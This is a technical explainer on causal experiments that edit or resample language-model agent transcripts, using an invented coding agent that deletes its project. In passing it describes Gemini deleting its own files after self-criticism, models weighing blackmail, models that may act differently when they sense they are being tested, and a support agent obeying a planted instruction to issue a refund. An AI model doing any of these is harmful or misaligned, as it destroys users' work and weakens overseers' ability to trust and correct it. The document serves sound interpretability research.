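# On-policy and off-policy edits to language-model agent transcripts

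## Agent transcripts and what it means to edit one

A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task. It runs commands, reads files and searches the web, step by step, until it finishes or stops. The agent's transcript is all the text from the first instructions to the latest tool result. To learn why an agent took a drastic action, researchers often edit part of the transcript and let the agent continue from the edited version. If an agent deleted a project after writing that it was a failure, they can remove that sentence, run the agent again and see whether it still deletes the project.

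When a researcher types a sentence into an agent's turn, it may be one the agent would never have written. Researchers call such text off-policy. Text is on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it at that point. If the agent responds differently to off-policy and on-policy text, the experiment may reveal more about how agents react to tampering than about why the original agent deleted the project.

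### The agent loop

The model in an agent only takes in text and produces more text. The harness, the program that runs the agent, does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from the standing instructions, a list of tools, some facts about the local machine and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a directory. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the call and its output to the end of the prompt, and sends the extended prompt back to the model. One user request can involve hundreds of these steps.

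Almost nothing carries over between steps except what the harness sends. The model's weights stay fixed during a run, and Codex makes every request self-contained, so each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. Servers store some computation from earlier requests to save work, but Bolin explains that they can reuse it only when the opening text matches exactly, so the stored results contain only what the model would compute again from the same text. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers building on Claude, says that earlier assistant messages (the model's turns) "don't have to come from Claude" and that developers can write them themselves.

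When an agent at step 40 reads that it ran a test at step 12, it is in much the same position as a stranger reading the log. Besides the text, it has only its own sense of what it would have written.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool, but developers often get that reasoning back only in encrypted form or as a summary. Systems differ in whether they send it back to the model. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* shows a conversation that keeps the visible output of each step and drops the reasoning. Codex, by contrast, sends encrypted reasoning back to the model along with the tool result. Anthropic keeps earlier reasoning in place by default on its newer models.

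When the reasoning is missing from a transcript, the model can see the command it issued but not the reasoning that led to it, so even an unedited transcript contains less than the model wrote. When the reasoning is kept, it can contradict an edit. If a researcher replaces a despairing sentence with a calm one, the model may still see several paragraphs of despairing reasoning just above it that the researcher can't read.

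### Text the model wrote and text it read

An agent's transcript interleaves text the model wrote with text it only read. The model wrote the reasoning, comments and tool calls. The rest consists of instructions, user messages and tool output, including error messages and the contents of files the model opened.

Post-training, the later stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant, typically trains the model only on the assistant's side of the conversation, as G. and Lindsey (2026) point out in *From Simulation to Enaction*. They looked for an effect of this on the model's entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). If the model gives token *v* the probability p(v), the entropy is H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), which is near zero when one token is almost certain. Across several model families, entropy was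 three to four times lower when a model was continuing its own text than when it was processing text from elsewhere. Before post-training, the models showed no such gap between their own text and that of other models.

Changing a tool result and changing one of the model's turns are therefore different interventions. Text in the assistant's turn is presented as the model's own writing, whereas a tool result, such as the message from a failed test, can say anything without implying that the model wrote it. How far the entropy result applies to agents is still open, since G. and Lindsey used short, simple prompts. They say they do not know how the effect behaves when a model's own text alternates with large amounts of tool output.

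### On-policy, off-policy and prefill

"On-policy" and "off-policy" are terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. On-policy methods learn from the current policy's actions, and off-policy methods learn from those of some other policy.

For a language model the situation is the transcript so far and the action is the next token. Any passage x₁ … xₙ that follows a prefix c (the part of the transcript before it) then has a definite probability under the model:

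P(x₁ … xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applies the terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" to edits of a model's reasoning. An edit is on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text from what comes before it. Sentences written by hand or taken from a different context are normally off-policy.

"Plausibly" is imprecise, because any long passage has a minute probability, even one the model wrote. Surprise per token, −log P, is a better guide. When a model samples from its own distribution, the expected surprise of the next token equals the entropy of that distribution, as G. and Lindsey note. Text whose surprise stays well above that level is probably off-policy. There is no sharp line between on-policy and off-policy text, so the usual safeguard is to sample the replacement from the model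 at the point of the edit.

Whether text is on-policy depends on its context, so a model's own words can become off-policy when they are moved. For this reason, Macar and colleagues count sentences from the same model's other runs as off-policy. G. and Lindsey tested the effect of moving text by asking a Llama model to describe haggis, keeping the first few words of its answer ("Haggis is"), and putting them at the start of its reply to a different request, to think of a food. The model's continuation had higher entropy than when the same words followed the request to describe haggis. The result held for all eight subjects they tried, from sports to philosophers.

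A prefill is text that someone other than the model places in the model's turn. Anthropic uses the word narrowly, for an assistant message at the end of a request that the model then continues. Researchers use it more broadly. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) include reasoning that breaks off mid-sentence, about the first 25 words of a visible answer, and a complete earlier turn followed by a user message. The broad sense suits agents better, since a drastic action may come many steps after the text the researcher is studying.

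Some of these edits are now hard to make on commercial models. Anthropic's API accepts a prefill in the narrow sense only for Claude 4.5 and earlier models. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a further restriction on the company's newest models. The API checks that each block of hidden reasoning comes back with exactly the text that originally preceded it. If a researcher changes an earlier message, the request fails unless the researcher agrees to drop the reasoning that came after the change. The rule covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on several other models. Anthropic introduced it to stop competitors from extracting the reasoning to train their own systems, but it also affects experiments, because an edited run may lack reasoning that the original run had. A fair comparison has to drop the same reasoning from both.

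### A coding agent that deletes its project

Suppose a coding agent has to make a failing test pass. Six times, it changes the code, runs the test and gets an error. It then writes "I am a failure", runs a command that deletes the project, and stops.

The example is invented, but users reported something similar in 2025. In June, Duncan Haldane, a technology entrepreneur, posted a screenshot of Google's Gemini giving up on a programming problem. *Self-loathing AI* (Cook, 2025) transcribes part of the message as "The code is cursed, the test is cursed, and I am a fool." Gemini ended the message by writing that it would delete all the files it had created, and *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself* (Engadget, 2025) reports that it then did so. In another case, Gemini repeatedly failed to fix a bug and wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times in a row (PC Gamer, 2025).

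Google's Logan Kilpatrick called the behaviour an "annoying infinite looping bug", and Windows Central (2025) reported that the company had made interim updates while it worked on a permanent fix. A looping bug would explain the 86 repetitions, but it is less clear how it would explain the deleted files. Haldane began to encourage the model and, Futurism reports, was then "genuinely impressed with the results". This was one user's impression, with no count of failures under either style of prompting. A more systematic study, *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026), cites the project deletion as a motivation and measures distress-like language in Gemini and in Google's open-weight Gemma models.

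None of this shows whether the self-criticism contributed to the deletion. Six errors in a row might have caused both. An investigator with the invented agent's full transcript could try several changes to it.

One edit is to insert a calm sentence. The researcher cuts off the transcript just before "I am a failure" and types a replacement, such as "This test is hard, but nothing is lost, and I can look at the code again." The agent continues from there. The replacement is almost certainly off-policy, because an agent about to write "I am a failure" would rarely write it, and a typical agent might not use that wording even in a calm transcript.

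Another is to delete the error messages from the first five attempts. This changes only text that the model read, and none that it wrote. The model's own turns remain, but they now describe five repairs to a problem that the transcript no longer shows. Words that were on-policy when the model wrote them may no longer follow from the text before them. Similar gaps occur in ordinary use. The tools in Anthropic's *Context editing* clear old tool results before the prompt reaches the model, and Codex replaces a long history with a shorter one when it nears the model's context limit.

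A researcher can also do the reverse and prefill the self-criticism. The researcher takes a run in which the agent failed six times and stayed businesslike, writes "I am a failure, and I keep breaking everything" into the agent's turn, and checks whether deletions become more common.

Resampling lets a researcher study the same step without anyone writing the agent's lines. The researcher cuts the transcript after the sixth error and has the model write the next turn again, say a hundred times. Perhaps thirty of the new turns contain self-criticism and seventy do not. The model then continues from each new turn until the run ends, producing a rollout, and the researcher compares how often the project disappears in the two groups. Every turn in both groups is on-policy. However, the researcher has less control, because the calm sentences must come from the model, and it may produce very few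 of them.

### Why it might matter who wrote the turn

A model may give foreign text less weight than its own, or a different kind of weight. Macar and colleagues found signs of this when they inserted sentences into the reasoning of models that were deciding whether to blackmail someone. Hand-written sentences against blackmail had little effect on the decision, while resampled sentences with a similar meaning had much more. The hand-written ones often fit badly, and the model ignored them or soon overrode them. Those experiments dealt with reasoning about a single decision, not long runs of tool use, but the same problem could arise in the coding example. If the agent deletes the project despite the calm sentence, the researcher may conclude that the agent's mood was irrelevant, when in fact the model had ignored a sentence that did not fit the transcript.

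The other worry is that the model may notice the edits. Wang and colleagues call this capability prefill awareness and distinguish two signs of it, detection and resistance. In detection, the model says that a turn attributed to it is not its own, which Claude Opus 4.5 did for 9 to 35% of prefills that went against its preferences. In resistance, the model drifts back to its usual behaviour, with or without comment. An agent that notices the edits may also infer that it is being tested, and leave the project unharmed for that reason alone. Because resistance often occurs without detection, an agent that does not object to an edit may still have resisted it.

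## What an edited transcript can show about cause

Suppose a researcher replaces the coding agent's "I am a failure" with something calm, and the project survives. Something in the edit made a difference, but it is not yet clear what we can conclude about the original run. It helps to describe the run as a causal model, which specifies which quantities in a system determine which others. Each kind of edit then changes one part of the model.

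### An agent run as a causal model

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a failed agent run as the sequence

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

The state sₖ is all the information the agent bases its decision on at step k, including its instructions, the tool descriptions and the full message history. The agent samples its action aₖ from the policy π(· | sₖ), so the same state can lead to different actions. The observation oₖ is the tool's result, and y is the outcome's score, from 0 to 1. For the coding agent, y could be 1 if the project is gone at the end and 0 otherwise.

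An intervention sets one of these quantities from outside and leaves the rest of the system to run as usual. Causal inference writes this with a "do", so P(y | do(a₇ = x)) is the distribution of outcomes when someone forces the text x at step 7. Since the policy is random, a single rerun shows little. The researcher has to run the agent forward many times and compare proportions. Shah's software offers five interventions:

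| Intervention | What the researcher changes | In the coding example |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | Draws aₖ again from the same policy | The agent rewrites its turn after the sixth error |
| Force an action | Puts a chosen text or tool call at aₖ | The researcher types a calm sentence |
| Replace an observation | Changes the tool result oₖ | The sixth test reports a milder error |
| Edit the context | Changes the history inside sₖ | The first five error messages disappear |
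| Swap the model | Uses another policy from step k onward | A different model takes over after the sixth error |

Resampling is the only one of these interventions that leaves every part of the system unchanged, and Shah calls it the null intervention. It measures how much the outcome depends on which output happened to be sampled at step k. Forcing an action can put off-policy text into the transcript directly. Swapping the model can do so less obviously, because the new model continues from turns that another model wrote.

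*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, places Shah's method in a family that changes one event and reruns the rest. Methods in this family differ in where they get the replacement event. *CausalFlow* (2026) gives a language model the failed step and feedback about the failure, and asks for several minimally edited corrections. A step counts as responsible if at least one correction turns failure into success. This shows whether a better step could have made the run succeed, but the agent, which didn't have that feedback, might never have taken that step. Resampling the step from the agent shows how often it would have succeeded on its own.

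### Forcing a text and happening to sample it

Take a fixed prefix c and a fixed text x, such as one particular calm sentence. In one experiment, the model writes its next turn over and over, and the researcher keeps only the runs in which it happened to write exactly x. In another, the researcher types x into the turn. Under the right conditions, both experiments give the same distribution of outcomes:

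P(y | c, X = x) = P(y | c, do(X = x))

We can separate the randomness into two parts. Let U₁ be the random numbers the sampler uses to write the turn, and let U₂ be all later randomness in the model and its tools. The turn X is then a function of the prefix c and U₁, X = f(c, U₁). The outcome y is a function of the prefix, the turn and U₂, y = g(c, X, U₂).

Keeping only the runs with X = x selects certain values of U₁ but leaves the distribution of U₂ unchanged, because U₂ is independent of U₁. The outcomes in those runs therefore have the distribution of g(c, x, U₂). Typing x bypasses f and gives the same distribution, because U₁ can influence the outcome only through the turn it produces.

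Authorship itself therefore makes no difference. If the tokens are identical, a sentence affects the model in exactly the same way whether the researcher typed it or the model sampled it. The model can still respond to a sentence that is unlike its own writing.

The equality fails when something outside the prefix influences both the turn and the outcome. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so someone who sees the expert open box 1 can be certain that the prize is there. If a person who doesn't know where the prize is opens box 1, the chance of a prize is one half. The action is the same, but the expert's choice carries information about the hidden location. Once the location is visible, observing the choice and forcing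 it lead to the same prediction.

### What the transcript leaves out

In an agent run, hidden reasoning can have the same role as the hidden prize. Suppose the coding agent reasons privately before it comments, and the harness keeps this reasoning in later prompts. Out of 1,000 runs from the same visible prefix, the reasoning is despairing in 200 and calm in 800. The agent then writes "I am a failure" in 160 of the despairing runs and 40 of the calm ones. Suppose also that this sentence has no effect, so the agent deletes the project in 50% of runs with despairing reasoning and 10% of runs with calm reasoning, whether or not it writes the sentence.

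Of the 200 runs that contain the sentence, 84 (42%) end in deletion, 80 of them despairing and 4 calm. If the researcher instead types the sentence after the reasoning in all 1,000 runs, 180 (18%) end in deletion. The sampled sentence appears to be a strong cause of deletion only because it usually follows despairing reasoning.

The equality holds again if the researcher includes the reasoning in the prefix and keeps it the same in both experiments. It also holds if no later step sees the reasoning, as in the OpenAI conversation format that discards it. Removing the reasoning from only one group can make those agents worse at the task. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on a family of models for agent work, compares keeping earlier reasoning with removing it before each new step. Keeping it improved results across agent benchmarks, especially in software engineering and long web searches.

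Researchers can't inspect this part of the state on recent Claude models. Several of the newest models also write progress updates between tool calls. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* describes these as notes on what the model just found and what it will do next. The notes come back encrypted, like the reasoning. The developer can read a summary, and the model gets the full note when the developer sends it back. If an agent writes "I keep failing" in a note, a researcher can't read the exact words or change them. The researcher can have the notes and reasoning dropped, but Anthropic warns that this can greatly increase the number of tokens the model writes next, which suggests that the model redoes some of the lost work.

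The state also includes the agent's surroundings, so if the first run changed files on disk, every rerun has to start from a copy of the disk as it was at the point of the edit. Shah avoids this by using mock tools and leaves real tools with side effects out of scope. Hosted models can also give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, because rounding depends partly on how the server groups requests. Shah's software therefore reports how often a replayed action matches the original.

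### The wording and the thought behind it

A researcher can always type x and see what happens, but the other side of the equality, the runs in which the model writes x itself, exists only if the model sometimes writes x. If the model would never write x, the edited run still correctly shows what this model does after reading those exact words at that point, but there is no natural run for it to match. Usually the researcher wants to know something else, such as what the agent would have done if it had been calm, and the typed sentence is only a stand-in for calm.

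Causal inference has a condition called overlap, or positivity. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* defines it as a non-zero probability of receiving each treatment within every relevant group of subjects. For treatment A and background characteristics L, this means P(A = a | L = l) > 0. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* explains that if nobody in a group received a treatment, the average outcome among those who did is undefined. In a transcript experiment, the content of the turn is the treatment and the prefix is the background. This agent may never write a calm comment after six errors, which would violate the condition.

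A treatment may be missing from a set of samples because it is rare or because the sampler cannot produce it. A calm comment that is absent from 100 samples might appear in 10,000. But most samplers cut off unlikely tokens, so some sentences will never appear, however many samples the researcher draws. Macar and colleagues used a "top-p" setting of 0.95, at which the sampler considers only the most probable tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. A sentence with even one token outside that set has zero probability. Anthropic sets the default at 0.99 on its recent models.

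When a study of people is missing a group, the statistician has to extrapolate beyond the data, as *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* explains. With a language model, the researcher can run the missing case. The model then has to extrapolate, because it is continuing from a turn unlike its usual ones, and it may process such a turn differently from its own writing.

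Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, found evidence that this happens in arithmetic. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, add three-digit numbers in small steps. They changed a digit in its working and checked whether the next sum changed to match. At one step of the addition, the next sum did so in 21.1% of cases. They then repeated the test with the model's attention frozen, which fixes how much the model draws on each earlier token. With attention patterns from unedited problems, the model followed the altered digit 73.3% of the time, compared with 14.7% for patterns from other edited problems.

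So the model relied less on its working after someone altered it. An experimenter who saw only the 21.1% could wrongly conclude that the model mostly ignores its own intermediate sums. But the altered digits were plain mistakes in a task with one right answer, unlike a calm sentence after a failed test. The experiment shows that an edit can change the process under study, but not how often this happens with comments in agent transcripts.

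### Three deletion rates

In a hypothetical experiment with the same coding agent, no hidden reasoning carries over. After the agent's sixth error, the researcher has the model write the next turn 1,000 times and runs each version to the end. The agent says in some way that it is giving up in 300 of these turns, and 90 of those runs (30%) end in deletion, while 70 of the other 700 runs (10%) do. The researcher then types "I give up, this is hopeless" as the agent's turn and runs the transcript from there 1,000 times. Deletion occurs in 120 of these runs (12%).

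The agent deletes the project in 30% of runs after giving up in its own words, 10% after saying anything else at that point, and 12% after one particular typed sentence. Across all the sampled turns, 160 of the 1,000 runs end in deletion, so the rate without interference is 16%. The typed sentence makes deletion less common than that, but slightly more common than in runs where the agent doesn't give up. With only 100 runs of the typed sentence, however, a 95% confidence interval around 12% would stretch from about 7% to 20%, which is too wide to separate it from either figure.

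It is tempting to put the gap between 30% and 12% down to the typed sentence being off-policy. That may be right, but the sampled turns also differ from the typed one in content. If G is the set of all giving-up turns, then

P(y | c, X ∈ G) = Σ P(y | c, do(X = x)) × P(x | c) / P(G | c), summed over every x in G

Each term contains the true causal effect of one exact text. The 30% is the average of these effects, weighted by how often the model writes each text. Suppose 100 of the 300 turns also announce a plan, such as "I give up, I'll wipe the folder and start again", and 70 of those runs end in deletion. The other 200 turns express only defeat, and 20 of those runs (10%) end in deletion. In that case, defeat alone has no effect compared with the agent's other comments, and the plan accounts for the whole difference. The typed sentence contains no plan, so 12% is about what the researcher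 should expect from it, with no distortion to explain.

Sorting samples by meaning therefore compares bundles of content. Epidemiologists have the same trouble with treatments that come in several versions. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of "starting breastfeeding", which covers different durations and different mixtures of breast milk and other food. Mothers who choose to start may also feed differently from mothers assigned to start by a programme. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* points out that a person has no single outcome under such a label, since each version may have its own. An experimenter who types a sentence into the transcript imposes one version, whereas sampling preserves the mixture that the agent would produce.

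Sorting turns into finer categories helps, within limits. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) add a variable to the causal model for the meaning of an action, which depends on the situation as well as the text. In their example, option "2" in an adventure game means hiding from a bear in one scene and facing a lion in another. They warn that too few categories hide differences that matter, while too many make the result hard to interpret. More categories also leave fewer runs in each. In the coding example, the most useful comparison for the typed sentence would be with the 200 turns that express defeat without a plan.

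All the sampled turns must also follow the same prefix. If the researcher pools comments from many different runs, agents may both despair more and delete more after ten errors, even if the despair doesn't cause the deletions. Macar and colleagues found an extreme case when they had a model decide which job applicants to interview. When the model wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejected the applicant 99% of the time, but the sentence had a tiny causal effect because the earlier reasoning had already settled the decision. They measured effects by comparing the rate of each decision just before and just after a sentence.

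### Keeping or rewriting the later text

In the coding experiment, the agent rewrites everything after the edited turn, so the result is a total effect, which covers every route from the turn to the outcome. For example, a calmer comment might lead to a different command, which produces a different error, which leads to a different decision three steps later.

A researcher can also keep the later text unchanged. Suppose the original agent commented at step 7, ran two more commands at steps 8 and 9, and deleted the project at step 10. The researcher replaces the comment, keeps steps 8 and 9, and has the model regenerate only step 10. This measures a direct effect, the part of the comment's influence that doesn't pass through the two commands. The total effect better indicates what would have prevented the deletion. The direct effect shows whether the model is still responding to the comment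 itself when it decides.

Text left in a transcript can carry the influence of something the researcher has removed. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B. They took reasoning that the model had written after seeing the hint but that never mentioned it, and placed the first part of that reasoning after the same question without the hint. Across 40 questions, the model still leaned towards the hinted answer, usually more strongly when they included more of the old reasoning. Similarly, the agent produced steps 8 and 9 just after calling itself a failure, so replacing that comment doesn't undo its influence on them. The old steps may also no longer fit the new comment, which would make them off-policy too.

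When the agent regenerates the text after an edit, it can restate an idea that the researcher removed. Macar and colleagues found that reasoning models often do this. If removing "I am a failure" barely changes the agent's deletion rate, the comment may not matter, or the agent may have written something similar later.

The addition experiments by Kang and colleagues show how much the results of the two approaches can differ. Averaged over the steps they tested, the altered digit carried over into the model's next output 39.3% of the time. They then let the model finish its reasoning freely and labelled 60 of the results by hand. The model openly corrected the error in 44 of these and carried it through to a wrong final answer in only 2.

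### Finding the step that decided the outcome

Developers often want to know which step in a long run was responsible for a bad outcome. Shah describes a customer-service agent that reads a message containing a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call issues the refund, but it only carries out a decision made in the previous step. Asking a language model to read the log and name the responsible step works poorly. Shah cites a best accuracy of about 14% on Who&When, a benchmark for this task.

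Shah's alternative is to resample each step in turn, run the agent forward and see how far the outcome moves from that of the original run. But resampling an early step also resamples every later one. Suppose the coding agent lists its files, then decides to start over in 20% of runs, and deletes the project in exactly those runs. In the run under study, it deleted the project. Resampling the decision lowers the deletion rate from 100% to 20%. Resampling the file listing does the same, even though the listing is irrelevant, because the agent then makes the decision again.

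Shah resolves this with a point-of-commitment rule, under which the responsible step is the latest one whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, since that is the last point at which a fresh decision could have saved the run. In this example, resampling the deletion command changes nothing, so the responsible step is the decision to start over.

The rule works less well when commitment is gradual. Suppose the agent carries out its plan only 70% of the time, and chooses to start over more often than before so that the overall rate stays at 20%. Resampling the deletion command then lowers the chance of deletion from 100% to 70%, so the rule selects the command. Collecting more runs can also move the answer to a later step, because narrower confidence intervals let smaller late effects count. Comparing neighbouring steps is more informative. The chance of deletion is 20% before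 the file listing, 20% after it, 70% after the decision and 100% after the command, so the three steps add 0, 50 and 30 points.

Neither calculation works well for steps that matter only together. Suppose the project is lost only if the agent both skips a backup and deletes the folder, and each mistake has a 30% chance of happening again when the agent redraws that step. If the agent makes both mistakes, the loss is certain. Redrawing either step alone lowers the chance of loss by 70 percentage points, so the two effects add up to 140 points, but redrawing both steps lowers the chance by only 91.

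The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, averages what each step adds over every order in which the steps could be kept. Let v(S) be the chance of loss when the steps in S are kept and the agent redraws the others. Here v is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 with neither step kept, 0.3 with one kept and 1 with both kept. The backup step adds 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21 if it is kept first and 1 − 0.3 = 0.70 if it is kept second, an average of 0.455. The other step gets the same share, and the two shares sum to 0.91, the full rise in the chance of loss from 0.09 to 1.

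Shah tested the software on a synthetic system with the same total of 0.91. It assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two steps that mattered and about zero to a third that didn't. In another synthetic test with three steps, the point-of-commitment rule correctly found the decisive one. Shah had built the causes into both systems, so the tests show that the estimators recover a known answer, but not how well the method explains the failures of real agents.

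The Shapley calculation has a problem with real transcripts, because the researcher has to paste old text after a new prefix to keep a late step while redrawing an earlier one. For example, the agent might fix the bug in its redrawn turn, but the next turn would still read "I give up". Many of the combinations in the average would be mismatched in this way, so the calculation reintroduces the off-policy text that plain resampling avoids.

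### Rerunning with the same random numbers

All these methods compare groups of runs. A developer who has lost a project may instead want to know whether it would have survived that particular run if the agent had written something else. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) stress in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* that this is a different kind of question, called a counterfactual. It concerns one past run with the same random draws, whereas an intervention produces new runs.

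Group rates don't determine whether a different comment would have changed the outcome of a particular run. Suppose the project is deleted in 30% of runs after one comment and in 10% after another. Out of 100 possible sets of random numbers, 30 would then lead to deletion after the first comment and 10 after the second. All, some or none of those 10 may be among the 30. For a run that ended in deletion after the first comment, the chance that the second would have prevented it could therefore be anywhere from two thirds to 1.

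To narrow this down, a researcher has to assume a mechanism that turns random numbers into tokens. The usual choice is the Gumbel-max trick. The model gives each possible token v a score ℓᵥ, the sampler adds a random number Uᵥ from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and the token with the highest total wins:

next token = the v that maximises ℓᵥ + Uᵥ

This reproduces the model's ordinary probabilities exactly and keeps all the randomness in U. Given a finished text, Ravfogel and colleagues infer random numbers that could have produced it, then apply the same numbers to a changed model or prompt. In an example from *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024), the model chose token A when A had a probability of 0.6 and B had 0.4. If a change raises A to 0.7, a rerun with the same random numbers is certain to produce A again, whereas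 a fresh sample would produce B 30% of the time. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the method to rewrite student work towards a different score while staying close to the original.

The new text can still differ a lot from the original. Ravfogel and colleagues altered GPT2-XL, an older language model, to place the Louvre in Rome, then regenerated sentences about the museum with the same random numbers. Rome appeared in 54.6% of the new sentences. Unrelated details also changed. For example, a founding by Bernard le Gendre in 1308 became a founding by Pope Hadrian in 1108.

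Agent runs are longer and diverge more. The method matches random numbers to positions in the text, so once an edited run diverges, a number first used for one word is applied to an unrelated one. Shah mentions shared random numbers as a way to isolate direct effects, but leaves them out because they are hard to apply across diverging transcripts. Pona and colleagues object that the method always favours the original tokens, even where their meaning has changed, as with option "2" in the adventure game. Their method works with categories of meaning and needs only samples from the model, so a researcher could use it on a closed commercial system. It predicts how an agent that acted cautiously before would act in the new situation, which is again a statement about a group.

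The choice of mechanism is also an assumption that no experiment can check. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that two mechanisms can agree on the result of every possible intervention and still disagree about what would have happened in a particular run. Reusing the random numbers also doesn't make an off-policy sentence more typical of the agent, because the model still computes its scores with that sentence in its context.

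## Resampling: letting the model write the replacement

To see what the coding agent would do if it stayed calm after its sixth error, a researcher can have it write that turn again many times and keep the calm versions, all of them on-policy. The experiment has six steps:

1. Choose the turn to study.
2. Restore the files and tools to their state just before it.
3. Have the model write the turn many times from the unchanged prefix.
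4. Sort the new turns into those that carry the meaning under test and those that lack it.
5. Run the agent on from each turn until it finishes.
6. Score the outcomes and compare the groups.

The sorting comes before the running so that nobody's knowledge of an outcome can influence it.

### Choosing the turn

The text of a transcript is a poor guide to which turns mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that paused twice during a geometry problem to ask, in similar words, whether it had made a mistake. The first pause left its chance of reaching its eventual answer unchanged. At the second, it suspected the position of one point, which did contain a sign error, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues also had language models pick out the important steps by reading the text. Capable models beat a baseline based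 only on how common such steps are, but they fell well short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements.

Du and colleagues find the important steps with rollouts. They run the model forward 50 times from each point in its reasoning and calculate the advantage of each step, a quantity from reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the chance of the outcome from the prefix s, and Q(s, a) is the chance after the model adds step a. In the earlier example, the coding agent deleted the project in 16% of all runs and in 30% of runs after it gave up, so giving up has an average advantage of 14 percentage points. This is smaller than the 20-point gap between runs with and without giving up, because the 16% already includes the runs in which the agent gave up. If the agent gave up 99% of the time, the advantage would be close to zero however harmful giving up was.

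Steps with a large advantage were rare in these experiments, so false positives are a serious problem. A search through 500 steps at the usual 5% significance level would flag about 25 of them even if none mattered, and a stricter level misses real effects. Du and colleagues model the chance of the outcome as constant between occasional jumps, which lets them pool the rollouts from neighbouring steps. They count a jump only if there is at least a 95% probability that it exceeds 10 percentage points.

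Picking the highest-scoring steps out of many also favours steps that scored high by luck, so a researcher should measure the chosen steps again with fresh rollouts. Macar and colleagues intervened at the five highest-scoring sentences in each piece of reasoning, then repeated the experiment at random positions as a control and got a similar pattern.

### Restoring the files and tools

AgentLens, a tool for rerunning coding agents, offers several levels of fidelity. According to Dreadnode's *Resampling & Replay*, the level that uses the fewest resources sends the same request again and saves the reply without running any tools. In the coding example, this would show how often the agent calls itself a failure after the sixth error, but not whether the project survives.

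AgentLens can run a full replay. It cuts the transcript just before the last tool results, copies the project folder as it stood at that moment, gives the agent the original tool results and lets it continue with real tools. Each replay gets its own copy of the folder, so many can run at once without interfering with each other.

Dreadnode calls this feature experimental and warns that it can't undo anything outside the folder, such as a network request or a command that changed another system. If the first run sent an email or altered a shared database, every replay starts with that already done. Running the agent inside a disposable virtual machine solves the problem for anything on that machine. Simulated tools solve it for email and payments, but someone has to decide what the simulation returns when the agent makes a call that wasn't in the original run.

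Search agents are easier to replay because searching mostly doesn't change the environment. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one of the ten documents an agent saw at a given step, then replays the run from there with the logged prefix intact. It repeats this for every document in every search. It attributes any later change in the agent's behaviour to the missing document, which is valid only if the agent would have behaved identically with all ten documents present. If the agent samples its text at random, the researcher also needs replays with all ten documents to measure how much the runs differ without the removal.

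### Sorting the new turns by meaning

Macar and colleagues sort sentences automatically. A small language model turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. Cosine similarity treats two embeddings as vectors and measures how closely their directions match. To find a replacement that expresses doubt, they sample a batch of sentences from the model being studied, at the point where the replacement will go, and keep those close to the target meaning. To remove an idea, they keep the sentences whose similarity to the original is below the median.

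This filter makes mistakes. It selected "Is there an action required for that?" as expressing concern about consequences, but the model wrote that sentence while deciding whether a routine email needed a reply. A median is also a relative threshold, so if it comes from the same batch of candidates, half of them will count as different from the original even when all of them repeat its idea.

Sorting errors usually make an effect look smaller. Suppose the agent deletes the project in 30% of runs after despairing turns and 10% after calm ones, and a fifth of the turns in each group belong in the other. The observed rates would be 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26% and 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14%, so a 20-point difference would shrink to 12. Researchers can estimate the error rate, and so the likely shrinkage, by checking a sample of the sorted turns by hand.

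Rare meanings are harder to get by resampling. If the agent writes a calm comment 1% of the time, a batch of 100 turns contains none in 37% of cases, and a researcher who wants 50 calm turns should expect to draw about 5,000. Drawing them takes fairly little compute, since no tools run at this stage. Running five calm turns forward 20 times each produces 100 rollouts, but they come from only five texts, any of which might be unusual. Cutting the transcript a few steps earlier may produce more calm turns, but the agent may also have met different errors by then.

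### Counterfactual importance

The simplest measure in *Thought Branches* compares the final decisions when a sentence stays in place with the decisions when the model writes something different there. Let Sᵢ be the original sentence at position i and Tᵢ the one that the model writes instead. A is the final decision in runs that keep Sᵢ, and A′ is the decision in the resampled runs. Macar and colleagues define the counterfactual importance of the sentence as

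importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

The sign ≉ means "is not similar in meaning to". D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

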